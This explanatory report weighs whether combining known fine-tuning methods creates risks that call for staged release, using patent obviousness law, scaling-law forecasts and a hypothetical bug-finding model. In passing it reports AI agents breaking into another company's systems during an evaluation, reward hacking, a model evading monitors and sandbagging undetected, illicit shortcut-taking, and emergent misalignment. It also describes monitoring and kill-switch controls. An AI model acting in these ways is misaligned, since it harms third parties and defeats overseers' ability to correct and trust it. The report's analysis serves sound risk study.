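# Judging whether combinations of known fine-tuning methods create new risks that call for staged release

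## What are staged release and a combination of fine-tuning methods?

Staged release means opening an AI model to users in steps, so that the developer can learn from each step before taking the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it published its text generator GPT-2 in successively larger versions. Restricted release is a related practice that gives access only to vetted users, or gives the public a version with some capabilities blocked. Both take the developer time and lose it customers, so it needs a reason to choose them. That reason is hard to assess when the model comes from a combination of well-known fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. A combination applies two or more known fine-tuning methods or data sources to one model, sometimes together with training in the use of tools.

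In a hypothetical case, a small company sells a service that looks for bugs in its customers' software. Its engineers download a general-purpose language model and train it on published write-ups of old security flaws. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model each time it makes a test program crash, and finally train it to operate a debugger and a command line. All of these methods come from the open literature. The engineers test the model on 100 exercises that each require finding a flaw and building a working attack on it. The original model solves 4. With any one of the three kinds of training it solves fewer than 10, and with all three it solves 41. The company now has the bug-finder it wanted, but the same model could help someone break into other people's computers, so the company has to decide who gets to use it.

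### What fine-tuning changes

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers used to calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The first and largest round of training sets the weights using a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them, usually with far less data and for a narrower purpose.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which makes each answer token more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The company might turn each write-up into an example with a piece of code, a question and a worked answer.

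Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, without worked answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program crashed. Because the reward depends on the result, the model can learn methods that nobody demonstrated. Some of these methods score well without doing the task. OpenAI calls this reward hacking in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

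Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", either its written answers or its full set of next-token probabilities. The student can gain some of the teacher's skill without access to the teacher's training data.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes any of the above methods cheaper. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two smaller tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), whose product it adds to W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Small teams can afford this and can share the result as a small separate file.

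Training in tool use has the model practice issuing commands to a search engine, code interpreter or other program, reading the output and choosing the next step. Developers do this with supervised examples, reinforcement learning or both. The methods therefore overlap a good deal, and one training run can easily involve three or four of them. The run doesn't have to be large. OpenAI noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

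Prompting and scaffolding do not change the model's weights. Prompting means putting instructions or examples into the text that the model receives. Scaffolding is software around the model, such as a loop that lets it try again after a failure, a file where it keeps notes, or a connection to tools. Scaffolding can still make a great difference to what the model achieves, and a developer who tests the model without it may miss this. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its most dangerous model capabilities, some of the danger thresholds refer explicitly to a model with tools or laboratory equipment attached.

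### From internal use to open weights

The release options differ mainly in how much the developer can take back afterwards.

With internal use, the developer can in principle see and stop everything, but it has to build the means to do so. OpenAI learned this in the summer of 2026, when its agents (models working through tools with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not until then covered every training run and test that used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20%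 as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It later added a central switch for its research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the switch cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that all requests fail if the switch itself goes down. The small company with the bug-finder probably has nothing like this, so even its internal testing carries some risk.

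Access for vetted users comes next. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and checks who the users are and what they want the model for. It can read their requests within agreed privacy terms, alter the model or close an account. OpenAI combined this restriction with a staged launch for GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the advanced security functions first, followed by a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses more requests.

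A public interface, such as a website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests to the model), brings in many more users, most of whom the developer knows little about. The developer still holds the weights and can filter requests, tighten refusals for suspicious accounts or take the model offline. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions that can halt a task midway, and it warns that they will sometimes halt legitimate work. The classifiers will also miss some harmful activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. A developer also cannot recall answers the model has already given, including any that a competitor has saved for distillation. Some developers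 let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, in which case the developer can inspect the training data and keep the resulting weights.

Staged release usually means giving access to vetted or registered users first and to the public later. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists it among the measures that developers of the riskiest models must consider. According to a summary of the code by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer might start with API access for registered users and open the model to the public once monitoring has gone well.

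Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over them, because anyone can copy the file, run it privately and fine-tune it further. The filters, account checks and monitors work only on the developer's servers, and a user with modest skills can train away the refusals. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Evidence from the hosted stages is also less useful here than it looks, because hosted users could not freely change the weights. The bug-finding company started from a model that anyone can download, so publishing its recipe would let others rebuild the result even if the company kept its own weights private.

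### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. Propensity is what the model tends to do in given circumstances. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends on capability, propensity and many other factors, including who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place.

Astra illustrates how a model's capability can rise while its propensity to misbehave falls. On capability, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned that the model had seen the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. On propensity, OpenAI gave both models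 very hard or impossible security tasks and left an illicit shortcut in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own tests in simulated settings, and good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how the model will behave across millions of real tasks.

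A model's lower propensity to cause harm does not cancel the risk from its greater capability. Propensity matters a great deal if the worry is that the model will act badly by itself, but much less if the worry is a criminal with a copy of the weights, who can retrain the model to comply. Capability is therefore the better guide for an open-weight release.

The two are also hard to measure separately. A model that tends to underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, will look less capable than it is. When OpenAI cannot overcome sandbagging, its policy is to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true capability. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected.

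### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Many developers set capability thresholds in advance to turn measurements into decisions. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, which it applies in three areas. In OpenAI's summary, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Its framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

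| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
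| Cybersecurity | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
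| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. For a High rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. For a High rating in self-improvement, it only has to tighten security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

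The main weakness is that the 2025 text does not specify those Critical safeguards, although it commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has done so. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted this gap and the absence of any details about the tests themselves. The gap began to matter in practice on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI later explained that a separate two-week pause in certain training was its response to the Hugging Face break-in. One large frontier run stayed on hold until 28 August. Using its own standard and mostly its own tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its first model at that level,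 and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The release began two days later.

The definitions in the table come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the same Critical wording for cybersecurity when it rated Astra, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation. A revision seems likely, because OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "evolve" the framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September the company was still working on a way to codify its newer training practices.

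These levels bind only OpenAI, but the bug-finding company could borrow them. Its model discovers flaws and exploits them automatically, so it may be at High if the exercises resemble real software. It is probably far below Critical, but that should be only limited reassurance. A combination can add a great deal of risk just by letting many more people carry out an existing kind of attack.

### Obvious, foreseeable, material

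The company's lawyers, engineers and critics could mean different things when they argue about whether its model was "predictable", because the word covers three separate questions.

In patent law, an invention is obvious if a skilled person would have arrived at it from what was already known. The bug-finder's combination of methods surely meets that test, because most engineers in the field would try security data, practice with a reward, and a debugger.

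A result was foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated that kind of result or harm at the time of the decision. Whether it meets this test depends greatly on how precisely one describes the result. Perhaps nobody at the developer expected the jump to 41 exercises, but they should all have expected a model trained on attacks to get better at attacking.

The added risk is material if the release would raise the likelihood or severity of serious harm, over a stated baseline, by enough to change the release decision. The company cannot determine this from the training recipe alone. To separate marginal from absolute risk, it has to know what attackers can already do without its model. It also has to know who would get access.

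Whether a combination is obvious, whether its results are foreseeable, and whether it creates new risk are separate questions. A combination that no expert would have guessed may only produce a better translator of medieval Latin, while an obvious one may produce a model that helps burglars. A developer may foresee that its model will explain how to pick a lock, and release it anyway because books in the public library explain that too. Obviousness and foreseeability depend on what people knew at a particular date, but the risk can change after the release, for instance if someone adds a fourth kind of training to the company's three.

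## Is an obvious combination a safe one?

A developer that wants to release a model like the bug-finder could argue that any competent team would have combined the same three kinds of training. Patent courts have a well-developed test for claims of this sort, and much of it concerns combinations of known parts. The test doesn't transfer easily to release decisions, because courts use it to decide who deserves a monopoly and hardly consider danger when they apply it.

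### The pedal and the battery

The American rule is in the US Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*. An inventor cannot get a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the effective filing date, which is usually the date of the application. (Older cases used the date of the invention.)

The steps for applying the rule come from the US Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966). A court first establishes the prior art, which is roughly everything publicly known at the relevant date. It then determines how the invention differs from the prior art and how much skill an ordinary practitioner has, and decides whether the differences would have been obvious to that practitioner. It may also consider circumstantial evidence, such as commercial success, a long-unmet need, or others'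 failed attempts to solve the problem. Graham had patented a spring clamp that kept plough shanks from breaking on rocks. All of its parts were old, and the improvement he relied on was to swap the positions of two of them so that the shank could flex more freely. The Court thought a skilled person who wanted more flex would have seen how to get it, and held the patent invalid.

The leading modern case on combinations is the US Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). Teleflex controlled a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. An older patent described such a pedal without the sensor. Chevrolet already used similar sensors in its trucks, and another patent advised mounting the sensor on a fixed part to keep its wires from chafing. Carmakers were switching to computer-controlled throttles, which gave pedal designers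 a strong reason to combine these ideas. An appeals court had nevertheless sided with Teleflex, largely because the older patents did not address the precise problem its inventor was trying to solve. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach as too rigid. It described the skilled person as someone "of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

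Under *KSR*, a combination of familiar parts is likely to be obvious if it only gives predictable results. The Court cited an earlier case about a paving machine with a built-in radiant heater, in which each part did only what it would have done if used separately. The Court also said that a combination being "obvious to try" might show that it was obvious. If there is market pressure to solve a problem and a limited number of identified, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try them. If one then works as anticipated, it is probably the product of ordinary skill. American courts often call this a reasonable expectation of success, which is less than certainty but more than a hope. A challenger still has to show more than that each part was known, because nearly every invention consists of known parts.

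The US Supreme Court reached the opposite outcome in *United States v. Adams* (1966), upholding Adams's patent on a battery. It had one electrode of magnesium and another of cuprous chloride, and started working when someone added water. Battery makers knew both materials, but their experience would have discouraged them from combining the two. They considered batteries that kept running when disconnected and heated up in normal use impractical, and water-activated batteries had succeeded only with fluids that damaged magnesium. Army scientists watched a demonstration and ran their own tests, but did not believe the battery was workable. In fact, it held a nearly constant voltage and ran at temperatures from −54°C to 93°C, and the government later put it to many uses without telling Adams.

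The bug-finder looks much more like the pedal. Customers want their bugs found, the list of promising methods is short, and everyone expected the training to help. The company's lawyers could still point to the size of the improvement. If the gains from the three kinds of training had simply added up, the final model would have solved at most 19 of the 100 exercises, but it solved 41. An American court would treat such a surprising result as evidence against obviousness, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the other evidence.

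### When an obvious step has a surprising result

Examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) follow three stages, set out in the EPO's *Problem-solution approach*. They pick the closest prior art, define the technical problem the invention solves, and consider whether the solution would have been obvious to a skilled person starting from there. Under the EPO's *Could-would approach*, for a solution to be obvious, the prior art must have prompted that person, at least by an implicit hint, to make the change in the expectation of some improvement. It is not enough that they *could* have made it.

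The EPO's *Part G* separates true combinations from mere collections of features. In a true combination, the features work together to produce an effect that is different from the sum of their separate effects, for instance greater. *Obvious combination of features?*, an unofficial reprint of the guidelines on xepc.eu, gives the example of a painkiller mixed with a sedative. The sedative seemed to relieve no pain by itself, yet it strengthened the painkiller in a way nobody could have predicted. The bug-finder is also a true combination by this definition.

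But a surprising result does not always make an invention patentable. According to the EPO's *Unexpected technical effect; bonus effect*, the result is only a "bonus effect" if a lack of alternatives would have led the skilled person to the same invention anyway. Another example in the guidelines, reprinted on xepc.eu, concerns a series of chemicals in which each new member kills insects better than the last. Making the next one is obvious, and remains so even if that chemical unexpectedly kills some insects and spares others.

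Mondaq's *EPO Technical Board of Appeal relies on bonus effect case law* describes a dispute over Amgen's patent on an oral form of the drug apremilast. The appeal board accepted that a skilled person might not have predicted the effects shown in the patent, but it rejected the claim because the prior art gave reason to expect some advantage. The EPO's guidelines change every year, and Murgitroyd's *EPO guidelines for examination* dates the latest edition to 1 April 2026, but this bonus-effect rule goes back to a decision published in 1984.

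The rule therefore treats whether a step is obvious and whether its result is foreseeable as separate questions. How often combined fine-tuning methods produce such surprises is an empirical question that a court's finding of obviousness cannot settle.

### What a court and a risk assessor each look for

Neither Congress nor the courts designed the obviousness test for release decisions, so it applies to such decisions only by analogy. Judging obviousness differs from deciding on a release in at least six ways.

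| Point | Obviousness test | Risk assessment of a release |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep patents for real advances | To decide who should have access, and when |
| Reference person | A practitioner of ordinary skill who knows the prior art | Everyone who might get the model, from novices to expert attackers |
| Date of judgement | Fixed, just before the effective filing date | The date of the decision, and again when circumstances change |
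| Baseline | What was publicly known | What people can already do with existing models and tools |
| Burden of proof | On the examiner or challenger who says the invention is obvious | Depends on the law or policy, but often on the developer |
| Size of the effect | Matters mainly as evidence of surprise | Central, together with its likelihood |

Most of these differences follow from the purpose of patents. In *Graham*, the US Supreme Court described a patent as society's reward for producing new knowledge. It drew on Thomas Jefferson, who had helped run the first American patent board and thought that someone entitled to use a saw, an axe and a plane separately should be free to use them together on one piece of wood. That is a good reason to refuse a monopoly on the combination, but it has nothing to do with whether the finished object is safe.

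The evidence in *Adams* shows how little the patent question depends on danger. The government relied partly on an 1880 patent for another battery containing magnesium. An expert who tried to build it started a fire while making one of the electrodes, then caused an explosion when he assembled the rest. The US Supreme Court took this as a sign that the older patent had not disclosed a workable battery, whereas a risk assessor would have considered the danger to people nearby.

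The choice of reference person can hide most of the risk. In *KSR*, the US Supreme Court adopted a fairly precise standard of skill, which was a degree in mechanical engineering or equivalent industry experience, plus familiarity with pedal controls. The equivalent for the bug-finder would be a working security engineer. The engineer can already find many of the flaws and so might gain only a little from the model, but a teenager with a grudge could gain a great deal. A test based on one level of skill will miss the teenager's gain, even though many more people are below that level than above it.

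Patent law's burden of proof is also poorly suited to release decisions. American courts presume that an issued patent is valid, so KSR had to show that Teleflex's claim was obvious, and an examiner who rejects an application must give reasons. If the evidence is inconclusive, the inventor wins. The equivalent rule for AI would release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, which is a bad default if the developer cannot take the weights back. OpenAI applied the opposite rule to Astra when it could not rule out a Critical rating.

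The EPO does not require an invention to be better than existing products, and a modest effect can support a patent if nobody expected it. A huge improvement that everyone expected may not support one, but it is the more worrying of the two for a release decision.

Obviousness and risk are also judged against different baselines. A published paper can make a combination obvious even if nobody has built it, but a risk assessor has to compare the release with what people can actually use, as OpenAI does when it asks whether a risk is "net new".

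### Four invented cases

A bus company fine-tunes a small model on its timetables and old complaints, then trains it to look up live departures. The share of correct answers rises from 70% to 94%. The combination is obvious, because any contractor would have suggested it and each method has its usual effect. It also adds no material risk, since the harm from a wrong answer is that someone can miss a bus.

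The bug-finder is probably obvious as well. Suppose that the best model attackers can already download solves 12 of the same 100 exercises, that the exercises resemble software used in hospitals and town halls, and that the company plans to publish the bug-finder's weights. The release would then add material risk by giving many people a skill they do not have now, even if every engineer in the field had expected the combination to work.

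Suppose an engineer at a law firm alternates training on contracts with training on knitting patterns. Her colleagues, based on published experience, warn that the knitting patterns will probably make the model worse at contracts. Instead, it gets much better at spotting clauses that contradict each other, perhaps because knitting patterns also often refer back to earlier lines. Like Adams, she has made known parts work together when experts thought they would not. Her combination could well pass the patent test, but it adds no material risk.

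In the last case, a laboratory discovers an unusual order of training stages that lets a model small enough for a laptop keep a much larger model's skill at troubleshooting virus experiments. Specialists had expected the skill to disappear at that size. If the laboratory publishes the weights, the added risk may well be material. The danger comes from the skill and from how many people can use it privately, so it would be the same if the laboratory had used a textbook method.

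Changing one fact in these cases can change the risk without affecting obviousness. If attackers could already download a model that solved 45 of the exercises, publishing the bug-finder would add much less risk, though the absolute risk would still be high. Conversely, if somebody else had described the knitting trick a month earlier, the engineer would have lost her claim to a patent, but the risk would have stayed the same.

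One reason to be more careful with an inventive combination is that nobody has experience with it. This makes forecasts less reliable, so the developer should probably test more widely. An obvious combination may have published results to learn from.

### Will others find it anyway?

A better argument for releasing the bug-finder is that if any skilled team would arrive at the combination, some team will, whatever this company does. On this argument, the harm will happen with or without the release, so the release adds very little to it.

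Patent law relies on similar reasoning. In *Graham*, the US Supreme Court said the problem was identifying inventions that nobody would devise or disclose without the incentive of a patent. In *KSR*, the Court was concerned about granting patents on advances that would happen in the ordinary course. In both cases the Court was, in effect, asking what would have happened otherwise, which anyone estimating marginal risk also has to ask.

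The argument is partly right, and some simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose that the published bug-finder would cause two extra serious break-ins a month until somebody else published an equivalent model. The added harm is then the monthly rate multiplied by the head start:

added harm = extra harm per month × months until an equivalent is available

The company's release causes 18 extra break-ins if the equivalent would have appeared after nine months, and 2 if it would have appeared after one. Obviousness tends to shorten the head start, which reduces the marginal risk of releasing a finished model. But a combination can be equally obvious in both scenarios, so the company still has to estimate the number of months.

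That estimate depends on practical matters that a patent court largely ignores. The skilled person of patent law knows all the relevant prior art and has unlimited money, while real teams have to pay for computing power and engineers. The write-ups of old flaws are public, but the company may also have years of private bug reports from its customers. Its engineers built thousands of test programs that crash in informative ways, and probably lost several training runs to reward hacking. Even a written recipe may not be enough, as the expert with the 1880 battery discovered. Publishing the weights would give the benefit of all this work to anyone who downloads them.

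The delay may also be valuable in itself. In nine months, software makers with early access to a hosted version could fix many of the flaws that the model can find. An attacker who built the same model after that would have fewer flaws left to exploit.

It also matters whether other teams release what they discover. Ten companies might build the same bug-finder and all keep it on their own servers, in which case the head start has no obvious end. If each company publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction that others will publish becomes self-fulfilling. A developer that relies on this prediction should therefore have some evidence about what its competitors intend to release, as well as what they can build.

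Obviousness lowers the marginal risk of releasing a finished combination, but it can also make misuse more likely, because criminals can read the same literature as everyone else. The added risk is greatest when a developer releases only one component of a combination. Suppose the company publishes only the version trained to use a debugger, which solves 8 exercises and seems unremarkable. The other two kinds of training are the obvious next steps, so the company should expect others to add them, and should judge the release partly by what the model could then do. If the missing step were inventive, the public would have some protection until somebody discovered or published it.

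A company that wants to rely on the argument can test it. The simplest evidence would be an equivalent model that anyone can already download. Failing that, the company could give a competent outside team the public literature and a fixed budget, and see how long the team, working under secure conditions, takes to match the bug-finder. If the team's model solves 41 exercises within two weeks for a few thousand dollars, the company's head start is probably short. If it still solves only 15 after six months, the company should not count on others to catch up soon.

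## Can the effect of combining known methods be predicted?

The bug-finder's jump to 41 exercises looks unpredictable in large part because it is well above the 19 expected from adding the gains as percentage points. That is only one of several reasonable ways to combine them.

### Two methods, four models

The simplest way to study a combination is to prepare four versions of one model: with neither method, with method A, with method B, and with both. The interaction is the part of the combination's effect that the separate effects of A and B do not account for. Suppose the four versions succeed at a difficult task at these rates:

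| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 20% |
| With A | 15% | 45.6% |

Method A adds 10 percentage points to a 5% baseline and method B adds 15, so simple addition predicts 30% for the combination. The actual figure is 45.6%, which is 15.6 points higher, and a developer might well announce a strong synergy.

The synergy disappears if the developer works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The original model's odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. A multiplies them by 3.35, to 0.176, and B multiplies them by 4.75, to 0.25. Applying both multipliers gives expected odds of 0.053 × 3.35 × 4.75 ≈ 0.838, which is a success rate of 0.838/1.838, or 45.6%. A third developer could multiply success rates instead. Since A triples the rate and B quadruples it, this developer would expect 60% and find the combination disappointing.

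None of these scales is right for every task. Percentage points are easy to explain but can give impossible answers. For example, if two methods each raise a score from 50% to 80%, adding their gains predicts a combined score of 110%. Odds avoid this and work well if each method gives a fairly constant boost on tasks of similar difficulty. Multiplying success rates suits tasks made of several steps that must all succeed. A developer should choose the scale before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would let them make the interaction look large or small.

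For a release decision, the interaction between methods often matters less than the combination's final score. Suppose the developer has decided that a 40% success rate would be worrying. Neither method crosses that threshold alone, but the combination does, even though its score is exactly the one predicted from the odds. The absence of synergy therefore does not show that the combination is safe.

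The same calculation makes the bug-finder's result less surprising. If each kind of training alone raises the score from 4 to at most 9 out of 100, multiplying the odds gives a predicted score of up to 36 for all three combined. The observed score was 41, with a margin of error of about 10 either way, so the gap between 36 and 41 could easily be due to chance.

Interactions are also hard to measure because the errors in all four scores add to the uncertainty. With 100 independent attempts per version in the two-by-two example, the 95% interval for the 15.6-point interaction runs from about 1 to 31 points. On the odds scale, the same results would be compatible with the combination's odds being anywhere from about 3.4 times lower to 3.4 times higher than predicted. Halving these intervals takes four times as many attempts.

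### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put different improvements on one scale. To compare, say, a gain on a mathematics test with a gain on a coding test, they converted both into training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a higher score after an improvement, and an unimproved model would need compute C′ to reach that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raises the score on that test as much as using five times the original training compute would.

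Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than their own experiments. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. These figures are dated, since the models are from 2023 or before, but they established that cheap additions can make a large difference.

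Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gain from combining methods would often be much lower than the product of their separate gains, because several methods aimed at the same task tend to bring diminishing returns. That product is the obvious forecast, and for methods with gains of 5 and 8 it would be 40. They could not test their suspicion because few studies reported both the separate and the combined results.

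The success rate of AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems, rose from 6.7% to 12.2% as its developers added six techniques one after another. The rate barely changed after the first addition, fell from 7.7% to 6.8% after the third, and rose to 10.6% after the fourth. Because each technique was added to the previous ones, we can't tell from these figures whether the fourth would have worked as well by itself.

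Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned technical papers, is another example. Letting it generate many answers and submit the most common one raised its estimated gain from 1,700 to 1.2 million on a hard mathematics test, but only from 5 to 6 on a test of school-level word problems. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high. If extra training compute hardly improves the ordinary model on a test, any improvement on that test converts into an enormous amount of compute. The measure is useful for a rough sense of size, but it's a poor basis for forecasting the effect of a particular combination.

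### Forecasts from smaller runs

More recent work uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs and then extended to larger ones. They usually predict loss, the average of the −log p terms that supervised fine-tuning reduces. A common form for fine-tuning is

loss = C × N^(−β) + E

where N is the amount of data, E is a floor that more data cannot lower, and C and β describe how fast the loss approaches it. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to mixtures by counting data from other subjects as worth some amount of data from the subject of interest. Its researchers fitted five numbers per subject from small runs, trying five quantities of one subject's data while holding the rest constant.

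Such forecasts can be very accurate. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) examined mixing specialised data into a model's original training. It used only runs with 0 to 5% specialised data to forecast the loss for a run with 10%. The forecast stayed close to the actual loss over 200 billion tokens and correctly placed the start of overfitting, when more training begins to harm performance on new text, at around 70 billion.

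Other mixtures are harder to predict. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, distinguishes an additive law, in which the mixture changes only the floor E, from a joint law, in which it also changes how much the model gains from more data or parameters. If the joint law holds, a mixture that looks unremarkable in a small model may outperform others in a large one. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that its formula, when extended to larger models, scored 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. In a case where the formula did poorly, involving data of different quality, the predicted best share of a data source was typically wrong by a factor of about three.

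Model merging, which combines the weights of separately fine-tuned "expert" models, is closer to the combinations at issue here. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the expected loss after merging k experts of size N as

expected loss = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

L∞ is the floor, A sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. The formula implies that the first few experts bring most of the benefit. However, it predicts the average over randomly chosen sets of experts. Ten experts can form 120 different sets of three, and a developer needs to know about the set they picked. The formula could predict the average accurately even if a particular pair of experts were dangerous together.

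A risk assessor also needs to predict performance on tasks, rather than loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes a method that predicts loss from the mixture, then test accuracy from the loss. The second step had low errors on all 14 benchmarks the researchers tried. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from earlier training runs. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional formula.

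*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from two earlier projects and found that scores on individual tasks more often than not followed no predictable law. Some rose and then fell, some had no trend, and some jumped suddenly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that forecasts of task scores are generally noisier than forecasts of loss, but can be reliable under controlled conditions. A developer should therefore trust a scaling law only after checking it on the same kind of model, data and task.

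Most of this research varies the amount or mixture of data within one kind of training. There is less evidence on combining different kinds, but it includes some strong interactions, and the order and length of the stages can matter as much as the choice of methods. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) reports that three stages of reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 9.64% to only 11.98%. The improvement was 7.9 times as large when supervised fine-tuning came first, probably because the model had already learned basic patterns of reasoning that reinforcement learning could build on. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often restored abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged, but could not do so if the supervised stage had gone on too long.

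### Thresholds and new skills

A forecast that is accurate on average can still be little help near a threshold. Suppose a developer predicts a score of 38% and the threshold is 40%. If the errors follow a bell curve and average 1.99 points in size, as in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, the true score has about a 21% chance of being above the threshold. With an average error of 3.56 points, the chance is about 33%. The uncertainty for a new combination is probably larger, because those errors come from training runs much like the ones used to build the forecasts. A developer who reports only "38%, below the threshold" leaves out the most important part of the forecast, which is the chance that the true score is above the threshold.

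A skill that none of the tested versions shows is even harder to predict. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it, and the original model succeeds at each step 5% of the time. Training on old security flaws raises its success rate at finding flaws to 80%, and training with a debugger raises its success rate at exploiting them to 80%. If the steps are independent, the original model completes the attack in 0.25% of attempts, a model with only one kind of training in 4%, and a model with both in 64%.

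Adding percentage points predicts less than 8%, and multiplying odds predicts 41%. Multiplying success rates gives the right answer, but the developer would have to know the original rate of 0.25%. On a test of 100 exercises, the original model would most likely solve none, so its measured rate would be zero and multiplying it would not give a useful prediction. The developer could instead test the two steps separately, where the gains are easy to see. This works only if somebody has correctly identified the steps that limit the model's performance.

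### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning tends to improve a model's capabilities in the areas the developer trains for, but it can change the model's propensities in ways that have no obvious connection to the training data. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues came across emergent misalignment in 2025. The online commentary *on emergent misalignment* recounts that they had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned habits. When asked, these models also rated their own alignment with human values as low, so the researchers tested these ratings and found them accurate. The models' outputs included claims that AI should enslave humans, and malicious advice in response to questions unrelated to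 code.

The training set had only about 6,000 examples. According to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a news report on the study's publication in *Nature*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 20% of test cases, while the original model gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was 50% after fine-tuning.

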